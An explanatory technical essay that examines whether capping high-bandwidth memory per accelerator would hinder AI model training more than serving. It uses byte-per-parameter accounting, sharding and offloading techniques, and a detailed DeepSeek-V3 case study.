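# High-bandwidth memory caps as a limit on AI training but not on serving

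## What accelerator memory holds in training and in serving

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main working memory of most accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory, and mount the stacks beside the processor in a single package. An accelerator can compute only on data that reaches its processor, so the amount of nearby memory and the speed of the connection to it limit which models the accelerator can handle and how fast.

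Developers use accelerators to train models and to serve them. In training, they feed data through a network of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and adjust them after every batch to improve the model's predictions. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. Training needs several times more memory per parameter than serving does, so limiting the gigabytes of HBM on each accelerator might make new models hard to train while leaving existing ones cheap to run. Such a limit might appeal to a government that wants to slow the development of more capable AI without taking away the AI that people already use. Whether it would work depends on what training and serving each have to keep in memory, and on how easily developers can keep it somewhere else.

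### HBM and the memories around it

HBM is one of four places where an AI server can hold data. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, give figures for a server with Nvidia's H200 GPU:

| Memory | Location | Capacity | Bandwidth | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | On the processor itself | About 50–112 MB | About 80 TB/s | Not given |
| HBM | Beside the processor, in the same package | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | About $20 |
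| Host memory (DDR5) | Attached to the server's CPU | 2–4 TB | About 200 GB/s | About $5–12 |
| Flash storage (NVMe) | The server's drives | Over 10 TB | 5–14 GB/s | About $0.10 |

Data in host memory also has to cross a link to reach the GPU. On the H200, that link carries 128 GB/s, about 1/37 of the GPU's HBM bandwidth.

HBM is fast mainly because it moves data over many pins at once. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) traces six generations of it. A first-generation stack, from 2013, had 1,024 data pins, held up to 4 gigabytes and delivered 128 GB/s. A stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, has 2,048 pins, holds up to 64 gigabytes and delivers about 2,000 GB/s. Nvidia put five stacks on its H100 and eight on the Blackwell chips that followed. The wiring takes up silicon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM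 wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026), one die of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, can supply 256 GB/s, against about 8 GB/s for a DDR5 die, but HBM needs roughly three times the wafer area for the same capacity.

So HBM costs more to make, but whether it also costs more to buy is less clear than it was, because the prices in the table predate a surge in 2026. Contract prices for conventional DRAM roughly tripled in the first half of the year, based on the quarterly rises listed by Tom's Hardware. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) puts HBM near price parity with conventional DRAM, even though HBM costs about three times as much to make. Tom's Hardware still gave HBM a fivefold premium per bit in August. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), which reports that server DDR5 has been more profitable than HBM since early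 in the year. If HBM costs three times as much to make and earns a thinner margin, its price must be less than three times as high. Samsung's explanation, in Digital Today, is that HBM prices lagged because it negotiates them once a year and other DRAM prices every quarter. The price gap will probably reopen. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

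HBM supplies both capacity and bandwidth, but they are separate limits. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, an HBM4 stack holding 48 GB of data can deliver all of it to the processor in about 30 milliseconds. A 64 GB DDR5 module takes about 1.25 seconds to deliver its contents, and a 4,096 GB flash card takes 17 minutes. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second, is a third limit and has grown faster than bandwidth. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. A manufacturer can also change a chip's memory without changing much else in the design. Nvidia's H100 and H200, for example, belong to the same generation but have different memory specifications. Nvidia reports their sales together, which complicates estimates of how much HBM bandwidth the industry has shipped, such as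 those by the research group Epoch AI.

### What training stores

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model turns a batch of data into predictions. A backward pass then computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the error. Finally, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights.

Adam, the usual optimizer for large models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance), and uses them to calculate how far to move the weight. Both averages carry over from one step to the next, so they take up memory throughout training. Developers mostly train in mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) for the forward and backward passes and 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each) for the updates. The updates use 32-bit numbers because a single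 update can be so small relative to the weight that rounding to 16 bits would erase it.

The number of bytes per parameter depends on which copies are counted. Yuan and colleagues count 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 8 for Adam's two averages, a minimum of 12. Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Infinity*, add 32-bit copies of the weight and the gradient, for a total of 20. Both counts correspond to real ways of running Adam. The table compares them with a served model and gives totals for a model of 70 billion parameters.

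| Bytes per parameter | Training, Yuan and colleagues | Training, Rajbhandari and colleagues | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Adam's momentum and variance | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 32-bit copy of weights | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 32-bit copy of gradients | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Total for 70 billion parameters | 840 GB | 1,400 GB | 35 to 140 GB |

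The training state consists of the weights, gradients and optimizer states. Its size depends on the number of parameters, the optimizer, and which copies the developer keeps and at what precision. It does not depend on the amount of data in a batch.

Training must also hold activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. Their size grows with the amount of data in the batch. For a model of 100 billion parameters and a batch of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that activations take about 2 terabytes, slightly more than the training state. Developers rarely keep them all. Instead, they use activation checkpointing, which saves the results at a few points in the network and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This reduces the 2 terabytes to about 50 gigabytes but requires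 roughly a third more computation. The figure of 12 to 20 bytes is a fair guide to what training must hold if the developer accepts that extra computation.

### What serving stores

A finished model needs no gradients or optimizer. Its weights no longer change, so there are no small updates for rounding to erase, and the operator can store the weights at lower precision, which is called quantization. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes methods that compress weights to 8 bits, or to 3 or 4 bits with very little loss of accuracy. The table therefore gives a range, from 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits down to about half a byte at 4 bits.

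Serving has a second large item, the KV cache. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it consults every earlier one. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens it stores two lists of numbers for each, a key and a value, in every layer. In 16-bit precision the size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2,

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for the bytes in a 16-bit number. (The heads are parallel units that do the looking-back.) The open model LLaMA-3 70B needs about a third of a megabyte per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of some 4,000 tokens. Its weights at 16 bits take 140 GB. An H200 has 141 GB, so the model fits on the chip and then has no room for even one such conversation.

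Each user needs a separate cache, and caches grow with the length of the text. At 128,000 tokens, LLaMA-3 70B would need 43 GB per conversation. Sixteen such conversations at once, plus the weights, would take about 830 GB, nearly as much as the smaller count of training state, 840 GB. LLaMA-3 70B already reduces its cache by sharing keys and values among groups of heads. GPT-3, from 2020, does not, and would need 19.3 GB for the same length of text that takes LLaMA-3 70B 1.3 GB. A later method, multi-head latent attention, compresses keys and values jointly and cuts the cache to about a tenth of what the original design requires. Even so, serving many users with long documents takes far more memory than the weights alone.

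The two phases of serving load the hardware differently. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and builds the KV cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the processor must read the weights and the cache again for each token. Ma and Patterson liken prefill to training because both process many tokens in parallel, and they find that decode differs greatly from both.

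Training and prefill differ from decode in arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves from memory. A chip's speed on a task cannot exceed its peak compute or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the task's arithmetic intensity, whichever is lower. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations per second and read 5 trillion bytes per second needs 200 operations per byte to stay busy. In decode for a single user, each 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes to read and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 and the processor is idle more than 99% of the time. Operators raise the intensity by batching, or generating tokens for many users each time the chip reads the weights. Batching does not raise the intensity of reading the caches, because each user has a separate one. Training and prefill reuse each weight across thousands of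 tokens, so they usually reach the compute limit first.

### Why a cap looks attractive

By the byte counts above, training needs 6 to 40 times as much memory per parameter as serving (12 bytes against 2 at the low end, 20 against 0.5 at the high end). Suppose a regulator capped every accelerator at 40 GB of HBM. A company could quantize a 70-billion-parameter model to 4 bits and serve it from one chip, with the weights taking 35 GB and the other 5 GB holding about 15,000 tokens of KV cache. To train the same model by the standard method, it would need at least 21 chips at 12 bytes per parameter, or 35 chips at 20 bytes, to hold the training state, not counting activations.

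An operator who runs short of memory while serving a model can compress the weights further, but someone training the model has much less freedom to do so because the updates need the precision. Until recently, the industry treated serving as the lighter job. Ma and Patterson note that inference accelerators were historically scaled-down training systems, and some were smaller chips with less memory. A cap would also be simple to state and fairly simple to check, because the manufacturer fixes the HBM inside the package and publishes its size, and buyers cannot add more. But a rule against training as such would require someone to find out what a data center is computing.

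The argument has merit, but it compares the ledger's figures, which are in bytes per model, with a cap on bytes per chip. Nobody trains a large model on one chip in any case, because the computation alone would take far too long.

### Sharding and offloading

Sharding means splitting a model or its training state across many chips, which then exchange data over a network. The simplest way to train on many chips is to give each one a full copy of the training state and different data to work on. ZeRO, a family of techniques that Rajbhandari and colleagues extended, removes the duplicates in stages. The first stage splits the optimizer states among the chips, the second also splits the gradients, and the third also splits the weights, so each chip permanently holds only its own slice. Just before a layer runs, the chip that stores its weights broadcasts them to the others, which discard them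 after use. At 20 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model spread over 100 chips takes 14 GB on each.

Rajbhandari and colleagues report that developers using an established mix of sharding methods needed 800 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs, or 320 of the newer A100s, to fit a trillion-parameter model for training. The V100s in their cluster had 32 GB of memory each and the A100 had 80 GB, so both sets of chips had 25.6 terabytes in total. Having less memory per chip raised the minimum number of chips by a factor of 2.5 but did not make training impossible. That higher minimum may not matter to a developer who already needs thousands of chips for their compute.

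Serving also relies on sharding. Ma and Patterson write that inference usually ran on one chip before large language models, but the weights have since outgrown single chips. Serving's network traffic differs from training's in that the messages are small and frequent, and a user is waiting for each token. A training run lasts weeks, and a short delay in any one exchange doesn't matter as long as total throughput keeps up. Extra sharding could therefore hinder serving too, conceivably more than it hinders training.

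The other way to work around a shortage of HBM is offloading, which means keeping data in host memory or flash and streaming it to the accelerator when needed. Yuan and colleagues offload the entire training state. Their system fetches each layer of the model while the chip computes the previous one, so training slows down only when the computation takes less time than the transfer. Each layer does a lot of arithmetic on a large training batch but very little during decode, so decode would spend most of its time waiting for transfers. For each token of an answer, reading the 140 GB of LLaMA-3 70B from an H200's HBM takes 29 milliseconds, while transferring it from host memory would take 1.1 seconds.

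### Four kinds of memory limit

"Limiting the memory of AI chips" can mean four things, and they do not have the same effects.

The argument above is about a capacity cap, which limits the gigabytes of HBM attached to each accelerator. Such a cap does not reduce the world's total HBM, and a company with a fixed stock could spread it over more processors.

A limit on bandwidth per chip makes chips read models more slowly without changing which models fit, slowing decode first. Halving the H200's bandwidth would double the read time from 29 milliseconds to 58, while a training run with high arithmetic intensity might lose little speed. Such a limit would tend to hurt serving more than training, which is the opposite of what the capacity cap is meant to do.

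The supply of HBM depends on how much factories produce and who may buy it. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the HBM supply by value in 2025 but only about 12% of the most advanced logic chips. This suggests that HBM, along with the packaging that joins it to the processor, held back AI chip production that year. A shortage of HBM reduces the number of accelerators available for every purpose. The US export controls of December 2024 limit China's supply by restricting sales of HBM to the country. In March 2026, Epoch AI put the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second and treated that total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve models. The total is a less direct guide to training capacity.

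Last, a rule could limit the memory of a pod, a group of accelerators with fast links to each other and only slow links to the outside. Sharding gets around a cap on single chips by pooling their memory, but the chips in a pod can pool only the memory the pod has. The effect of the rule then depends largely on whether it counts only HBM or also host memory and flash. One server in Rajbhandari and colleagues' cluster held 16 GPUs with half a terabyte of HBM between them, far too little for the 1.8 terabytes of training state of a 100-billion-parameter model. It also had 1.5 terabytes of host memory and 28 terabytes of flash.

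### When a cap is selective

A memory cap is selective if it raises the cost of training a model by a larger factor than it raises the cost of serving it. The training factor is the cost of training the model under the cap divided by the cost of training it to the same quality without the cap. The serving factor is the same ratio for serving the model to the same number of users at the same speed. Cost here includes chips, networking, host memory, electricity and time.

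If a cap made training cost 3 times as much and serving 1.1 times, it would be strongly selective. If both came to cost 1.3 times as much, it would be a general tax on AI, whatever its purpose. Serving costs could also rise by a larger factor than training costs. These factors matter more than the dollars added, because training and serving budgets can differ widely in size, and the same increase may be trivial to one and ruinous to the other. A cap that made training impossible would have an infinite factor. Sharding and offloading keep training possible at a higher cost, although a quick reading of the bytes needed per parameter might suggest a nearly infinite factor. The actual increase has to be calculated for particular models on particular chips.

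## Training DeepSeek-V3 under a per-chip memory cap

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is a good test of a capacity cap because DeepSeek published the size of the cluster, the number formats and the way it split the model across the chips. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek (2024) says it trained the 671-billion-parameter model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each H800 has 80 GB of memory, and DeepSeek joins the chips with fast NVLink inside a server and slower 400-gigabit InfiniBand between servers.

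DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to eight of them. One more expert processes every token. As a result, only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are used for any one token, but training has to store all of them. This should make a memory cap more effective. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need 18 times as much arithmetic for the same training state, so it would be trained on many more chips and each would store less of that state.

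### The training state and the cluster

DeepSeek stored Adam's momentum and variance in 16-bit numbers, half the usual size, but kept 32-bit gradients and a 32-bit copy of the weights. With 16-bit working weights, each parameter needs 14 bytes (2 for the working weight, 4 for the 32-bit copy, 4 for the gradient, and 2 each for momentum and variance). *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) uses the same count. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so a system that keeps only an 8-bit working copy would need 13 bytes. At 14 bytes each, 671 billion parameters need 9.4 terabytes, and the cluster had 164 terabytes of HBM.

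| HBM per chip | HBM in 2,048 chips | Share taken by training state | Fewest chips that can hold the state | Training time on that many chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 164 TB | 6% | 118 | 2.7 years |
| 40 GB | 82 TB | 11% | 235 | 1.4 years |
| 16 GB | 33 TB | 29% | 588 | 6.5 months |

The last column divides the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reports for the whole training by the number of chips, assuming each chip would work at the same speed in a smaller cluster. The training state would have fit on 118 chips, but training on those alone would have taken nearly three years. DeepSeek used the other 1,930 chips to shorten that to 57 days. Even under a 16 GB cap, the cluster would have had 3.5 times as many chips as it needed to hold the state.

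This is not peculiar to DeepSeek-V3. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If each chip does *F* useful operations per second and the run lasts *T* seconds, the developer needs 6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ (*F* × *T*) chips. Dividing the training state by that number gives

state per chip = bytes per parameter × *F* × *T* × (total parameters ÷ active parameters) ÷ (6 × tokens).

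The training state per chip does not depend on the model's size, because a model twice as large has twice the training state but also needs twice as many chips for the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3's main training phase took 54 days, with each chip doing about 340 trillion useful operations per second, and the model has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones. With these values, the formula gives 4.6 GB per chip.

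The formula also implies that a cap is more restrictive when chips are faster, because a run of the same length needs fewer chips and each must hold a larger share of the state. In tests in Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, the newer GB200 trained DeepSeek-V3 about 2.8 times as fast per chip as the H100. At that speed, a 54-day run would need about 700 chips holding 13 GB of state each, and a 16 GB cap would leave little room for anything else. A cap is also more restrictive for sparser models such as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and 32 billion active, a ratio of 31. But a developer in that position could use more chips for a shorter time, with roughly the same total chip-hours, so a cap on fast chips raises the smallest practical cluster size well before it raises the number of chip-hours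 needed.

### Dividing the state among the chips

The figure of 4.6 GB assumes that the cluster stores everything once. Real layouts store some of it several times, because a chip that already has the weights it needs doesn't have to wait for the network. The memory per chip limits this duplication, so a cap can slow training by making chips wait for the network more often.

DeepSeek used pipeline parallelism to cut the model's 61 layers into 16 stages of about four layers, with 128 chips working on each stage. Small portions of the batch, called micro-batches, pass from stage to stage, and chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Within each stage, DeepSeek used expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. It spread the 256 experts of each layer over 64 chips, four to a chip, so tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. Since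 a stage has 128 chips, the cluster holds two copies of each expert, and every chip in the stage has its own copy of the attention weights.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. This reduces both the state and the activations held on each chip, but the chips must exchange partial results within every layer. DeepSeek saved enough memory in other ways to train V3 without it.

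ZeRO's three stages remove the remaining duplicates. Zhang and Su calculate the effect for a hypothetical layout on 1,024 chips, with 16 pipeline stages but each layer's experts spread over only eight chips. One column of the table shows their results, and the other applies their parameter counts to a chip in a typical stage of DeepSeek's layout. Both columns count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.

| What ZeRO splits | DeepSeek's layout | Zhang and Su's layout |
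|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.3 GB | 81.5 GB |
| Optimizer states (stage 1) | 11.8 GB | 40.5 GB |
| Optimizer states and gradients (stage 2) | 7.1 GB | 19.9 GB |
| Optimizer states, gradients and weights (stage 3) | 4.7 GB | 9.7 GB |

DeepSeek used ZeRO stage 1. Its pipeline schedule, DualPipe, runs micro-batches through the pipeline from both ends, so each chip holds the weights of two pipeline stages. That brings the total state per chip to between 15 and 21 GB, depending on whether the chip also holds two sets of gradients. The state would still fit under a 40 GB cap without any change to the layout, but it probably would not fit under a 16 GB cap, and DeepSeek would then have to divide it more finely.

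Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, a system for training on consumer GPUs, point out that splitting the optimizer states across chips adds no network traffic. Splitting the gradients adds some when a chip works through several micro-batches before each update, and splitting the weights always does. In DeepSeek's layout, a chip handles about 120 micro-batches per update. Under stage 3, which splits the weights as well, it would have to fetch some 2.6 GB of weights for each micro-batch's forward pass and again for its backward pass. The two fetches would take about 0.1 seconds in total over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, and the gradients would roughly double the traffic, bringing the time to about 0.2 seconds. The arithmetic for a micro-batch takes about 0.17 seconds, so stage 3 could easily leave the chips waiting for the network.

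A deeper pipeline adds less overhead. With 32 pipeline stages of two layers each, and ZeRO still at stage 1, each chip would hold about 7.3 GB of state. In a simple schedule, doubling the number of stages would leave chips idle about 11% of the time, as before, if the total batch stayed the same, because there would be half as many pipelines and each would get twice as many micro-batches. The main difficulty is balancing the work, since a stage with only two layers leaves less scope to offset a slow layer with a fast one.

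### Activations take more room than the state

The training state is only part of what each chip holds. Nvidia measured the memory for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips, with four pipeline stages and experts spread over 64 chips, before applying any of its memory-saving methods:

| Item | Memory per chip |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 36.4 GB |
| 32-bit weights and optimizer states | 32.1 GB |
| Activations | 131.0 GB |
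| Total | 199.5 GB |

Activations make up nearly two-thirds of the total, and serving does not have to keep them. They are also harder to divide, because pipeline and expert parallelism split the model's parameters but leave the activation memory on each chip about the same. A deeper pipeline gives each chip fewer layers, but it needs more micro-batches in progress at once to keep all the stages busy, and the chip must store activations for each micro-batch until its backward pass.

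Even so, Nvidia brought the total under 80 GB. It saved 26.3 GB by applying the router's weights earlier in the calculation, which gives the same result but leaves fewer intermediate values to store. Storing some activations in 8-bit numbers saved 16 GB. Selective recomputation, which repeats only operations that need little compute, saved another 42.4 GB and added less than 5% to the total compute. If these savings don't overlap, 46 GB of activations remain. DeepSeek recomputed some of the same operations in its run.

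Full recomputation, which keeps only the input to each layer, saves far more memory. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the length DeepSeek used, the input to a layer of DeepSeek-V3 takes 59 MB, while all the activations inside the layer take about 2 GB. Full recomputation usually adds a third to the compute. It adds somewhat more in a mixture of experts, because recalculating an expert's output means sending the tokens across the network again.

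### Fitting the run under 40 and 16 GB

At 40 GB per chip, DeepSeek's layout would leave about 20 GB for activations after storing the training state. Selective recomputation would probably not shrink the activations enough to fit, but full recomputation would. The saved inputs would take about 4 GB and the layer being recomputed about 2 GB, leaving room for buffers. Since the original run already did some recomputation, the cap would increase the chip time needed for training by a factor of about 1.3. Splitting each sequence between two chips might add less.

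The budget is much tighter at 16 GB. This estimate assumes 32 pipeline stages, ZeRO stage 1 and full recomputation. The allowances for communication buffers and fragmentation (unusable gaps between allocated blocks of memory) come from Zhang and Su.

| Item | Memory per chip |
|---|---|
| Training state | 7.3 GB |
| Saved layer inputs for 32 micro-batches | 3.5 GB |
| Activations of the layer under recomputation | About 2 GB |
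| Communication buffers | 0.8–2 GB |
| Total | 13.6–14.8 GB |
| Total with 5–30% fragmentation | 14.3–19.2 GB |

So activations stop fitting at a cap of about 16 GB, unless the developer also splits the work on each sequence between chips. Using two chips would roughly halve the activations and bring the total down to between 11 and 16 GB. Nvidia used this technique, called two-way tensor parallelism, in its own H100 configuration.

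Whether DeepSeek-V3's largest layer fits under a memory cap depends on how the developer divides it. An expert layer has 11.5 billion parameters and takes 23 GB in 16-bit numbers. ZeRO stage 3 on its own assembles each layer in full on every chip before using it, so it would fail under a 16 GB cap, and also under a 40 GB cap because the backward pass needs room for the layer's gradients as well. With expert parallelism, no chip assembles the whole layer. The largest single matrices are then the table that turns tokens into vectors and the one that turns vectors back into tokens, at 1.9 GB each. Developers can split these too. Rajbhandari and colleagues describe memory-centric tiling, which breaks a large operation into pieces and runs them one after another.

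No such method can work below 4.6 GB per chip, because at that cap the training state alone would fill the memory of all 2,048 chips. A developer could still train under a lower cap by adding chips or by using the kind of offloading described in *HyperOffload* (2026), which shortened training steps by 2% to 12.3% in a small DeepSeek-V3 test.

A tight cap could also slow training indirectly. Nvidia found that moving tokens between experts on different servers takes 40% to 60% of training time without optimization. Better communication software cut this to between 30% and 40% on H100s, and running the transfers during the arithmetic cut the remaining delay to under 5%. But this overlap needs extra buffers, which Nvidia could fit on an 80 GB chip only because it had saved memory with 8-bit numbers. If a cap made the overlap impossible, each training step would take about 1.5 times as long. Allowing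 for this and full recomputation, training at 16 GB would take anywhere from 1.3 to 1.9 times as long. These rough estimates assume that the developer runs the same 2,048 chips for longer.

No one has trained DeepSeek-V3 on otherwise identical chips with different amounts of memory. The nearest thing is Nvidia's comparison of the 80 GB H100 with the 192 GB GB200:

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
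| HBM per chip | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Chips | 1,024 | 256 |
| Pipeline stages | 8 | 4 |
| Tensor parallelism | Two-way | None |
| Operations recomputed | Four kinds | One kind |
| Trillion operations per second per chip | 368 | 1,048 |

The H100's smaller memory forced Nvidia to divide the model more finely and recompute more of it. Yet the H100 reached 18% of its rated peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 2,000 trillion operations per second, while the GB200 reached 21% of its peak of about 5,000 trillion. The GB200's much faster network should have widened that gap, and its processor, which could not always issue instructions fast enough, should have narrowed it. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of memory, but it gives no sign that having less than half as much severely handicapped the H100.

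### Optimizers and number formats that need less memory

Developers had reasons to shrink the training state before anyone proposed a cap, and their methods would further weaken a cap. The most direct method is to store Adam's averages at lower precision. Nvidia's software can store them as 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and convert them to 32 bits only during the update. Another method is to replace Adam with the Muon optimizer, which keeps one running average per weight instead of two. Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon in 2025.

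The table applies several training recipes to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters. The Muon figures assume that Muon updates every parameter, although developers usually train a few, such as the token embeddings, with Adam.

| Recipe | Bytes per parameter | Training state | Per chip on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, as Rajbhandari and colleagues count it | 20 | 13.4 TB | 6.6 GB |
| DeepSeek's | 14 | 9.4 TB | 4.6 GB |
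| DeepSeek's, with Muon and a 16-bit average | 12 | 8.1 TB | 3.9 GB |
| DeepSeek's, with 8-bit averages and 8-bit working weights | 11 | 7.4 TB | 3.6 GB |
| Schultheis and Alistarh's | 9 | 6.0 TB | 2.9 GB |

Schultheis and Alistarh reach 9 bytes per parameter by dropping 32-bit storage and keeping the master weights, gradients and both averages in 16 bits. They round up or down at random, with the probability of rounding up proportional to the remainder, so that small updates are preserved on average. They tested this on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and whether it would work for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's is an open question.

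Training in FP8 or FP4 (8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers) saves less of the state than the names suggest, because these formats apply mainly to the matrix multiplications. Nvidia advises keeping the master weights and main gradients at higher precision, so going from 16-bit to 4-bit working weights removes only 1.5 of DeepSeek's 14 bytes per parameter. The larger saving is in activations, because the stored inputs to those multiplications shrink by half in FP8 and by three-quarters in FP4.

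Recent work has shrunk the optimizer states further. *ResQAdam* (2026) is a version of Adam for quantization-aware training, which trains a model to tolerate low-precision weights. On three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, it used 71% to 73% less memory for optimizer states than the standard version. Peak memory fell by only 15% to 20%, from 99 GB to 80 GB for the largest model, because activations, weights and gradients still took up most of the space. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026) studies how to store Adam's states in 4 bits. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes a problem with low-precision states called staleness. The running averages in these states change only slightly at each step, and if rounding removes the change, the stored value stops moving. The paper examines resetting the states periodically as a remedy.

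This would matter little to DeepSeek, which had memory to spare, but it matters to developers who use nearly all of their chips' memory. Most of those developers have far fewer than 2,048 chips.

### Training on a single server

An eight-chip server with 80 GB per chip has 640 GB of HBM. At 14 bytes per parameter, that holds the training state of a 46-billion-parameter model, not counting activations. A 40 GB cap per chip would reduce the limit to 23 billion parameters, and a 16 GB cap to 9 billion. A 32-billion-parameter model has 448 GB of training state, which would fit on one uncapped server but would need two servers under a 40 GB cap and four under a 16 GB cap.

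Such a person is usually fine-tuning, which means adapting a finished model with a little new data. Fine-tuning has the same training state per parameter as the original training but uses far fewer tokens, and the number of tokens is in the denominator of the formula above. One server might be enough for the arithmetic while the state needs several. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that one server with 16 GPUs of 32 GB had enough compute to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in a reasonable time, but the usual sharding methods needed more than eight such servers to hold the model. A company that rents chips by the hour can take eight servers and finish sooner, perhaps for not much more money, but a university group that owns one server can't. Yuan and colleagues cite a survey of 167 US universities in which only two had, on average, more than one H100 available per student.

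Small trainers can work around the limit. Schultheis and Alistarh's basic system could train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a gaming card with 16 GB of memory, but it ran out of memory at 1.5 billion parameters. With recomputation, 16-bit optimizer states and offloading, the same card trained a 7-billion-parameter model and used 70% of its peak compute. This required about 54 GB of host memory, close to the limit of a high-end gaming PC.

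On four larger gaming cards with 24 GB each, a 32-billion-parameter model trained at 3,400 tokens per second. At that rate, processing DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take 138 years. A memory cap would therefore first affect people who lack the compute to train a frontier model anyway, while a developer with thousands of chips could split the same training state across enough of them to stay under the cap.

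## Serving DeepSeek-V3 and R1 under the same cap

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason at length before answering. Both models have the same architecture and 671 billion parameters, so they need the same amount of memory to serve. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 671 GB, one-fourteenth of the training state. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, put a 4-bit version at about 400 GB. That is more than half the 8-bit size because 4-bit versions keep some weights at higher precision.

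| HBM per chip | Fewest chips for 8-bit weights | Fewest chips for 4-bit weights | Fewest chips for the training state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 9 | 5 | 118 |
| 40 GB | 17 | 10 | 235 |
| 16 GB | 42 | 25 | 588 |

Halving the memory per chip doubles the minimum number of chips for both serving and training. But DeepSeek trained on 17 times the minimum, while a small operator may serve on barely more than the minimum. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, which is enough for the 4-bit weights but just short of what the 8-bit weights need. The 4-bit model would need two eight-chip servers under a 40 GB cap and four under a 16 GB cap. An operator with a few dozen users would then pay two or four times as much for hardware, with no more users to share the cost. These counts exclude memory for the KV cache.

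### KV cache per token

Llama-3.1 405B, a conventional dense model from Meta, has 126 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. In 16-bit precision, it stores 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token of conversation.

DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention. For each token, each layer stores 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values of all 128 heads, and another 64 that encode the token's position. Over 61 layers that comes to 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, about a seventh of Llama's figure. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same totals for both models, along with 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B.

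Caches have shrunk a great deal since then. The table counts only the part of the cache that grows with the text.

| Model | Cache per token | One conversation of 128,000 tokens | 1,000 such conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 66 GB | 66 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 70 KB | 9.0 GB | 9.0 TB |
| Kimi K3 | About 25 KB | About 3 GB | About 3 TB |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 23 KB | 2.9 GB | 2.9 TB |
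| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 3.6 KB | About 0.5 GB | About 0.5 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.11 GB | 0.11 TB |

A thousand long conversations with V3 would need almost as much memory as its 9.4-terabyte training state. The same number with V4.1-Flash would fit in the HBM of two 80 GB chips.

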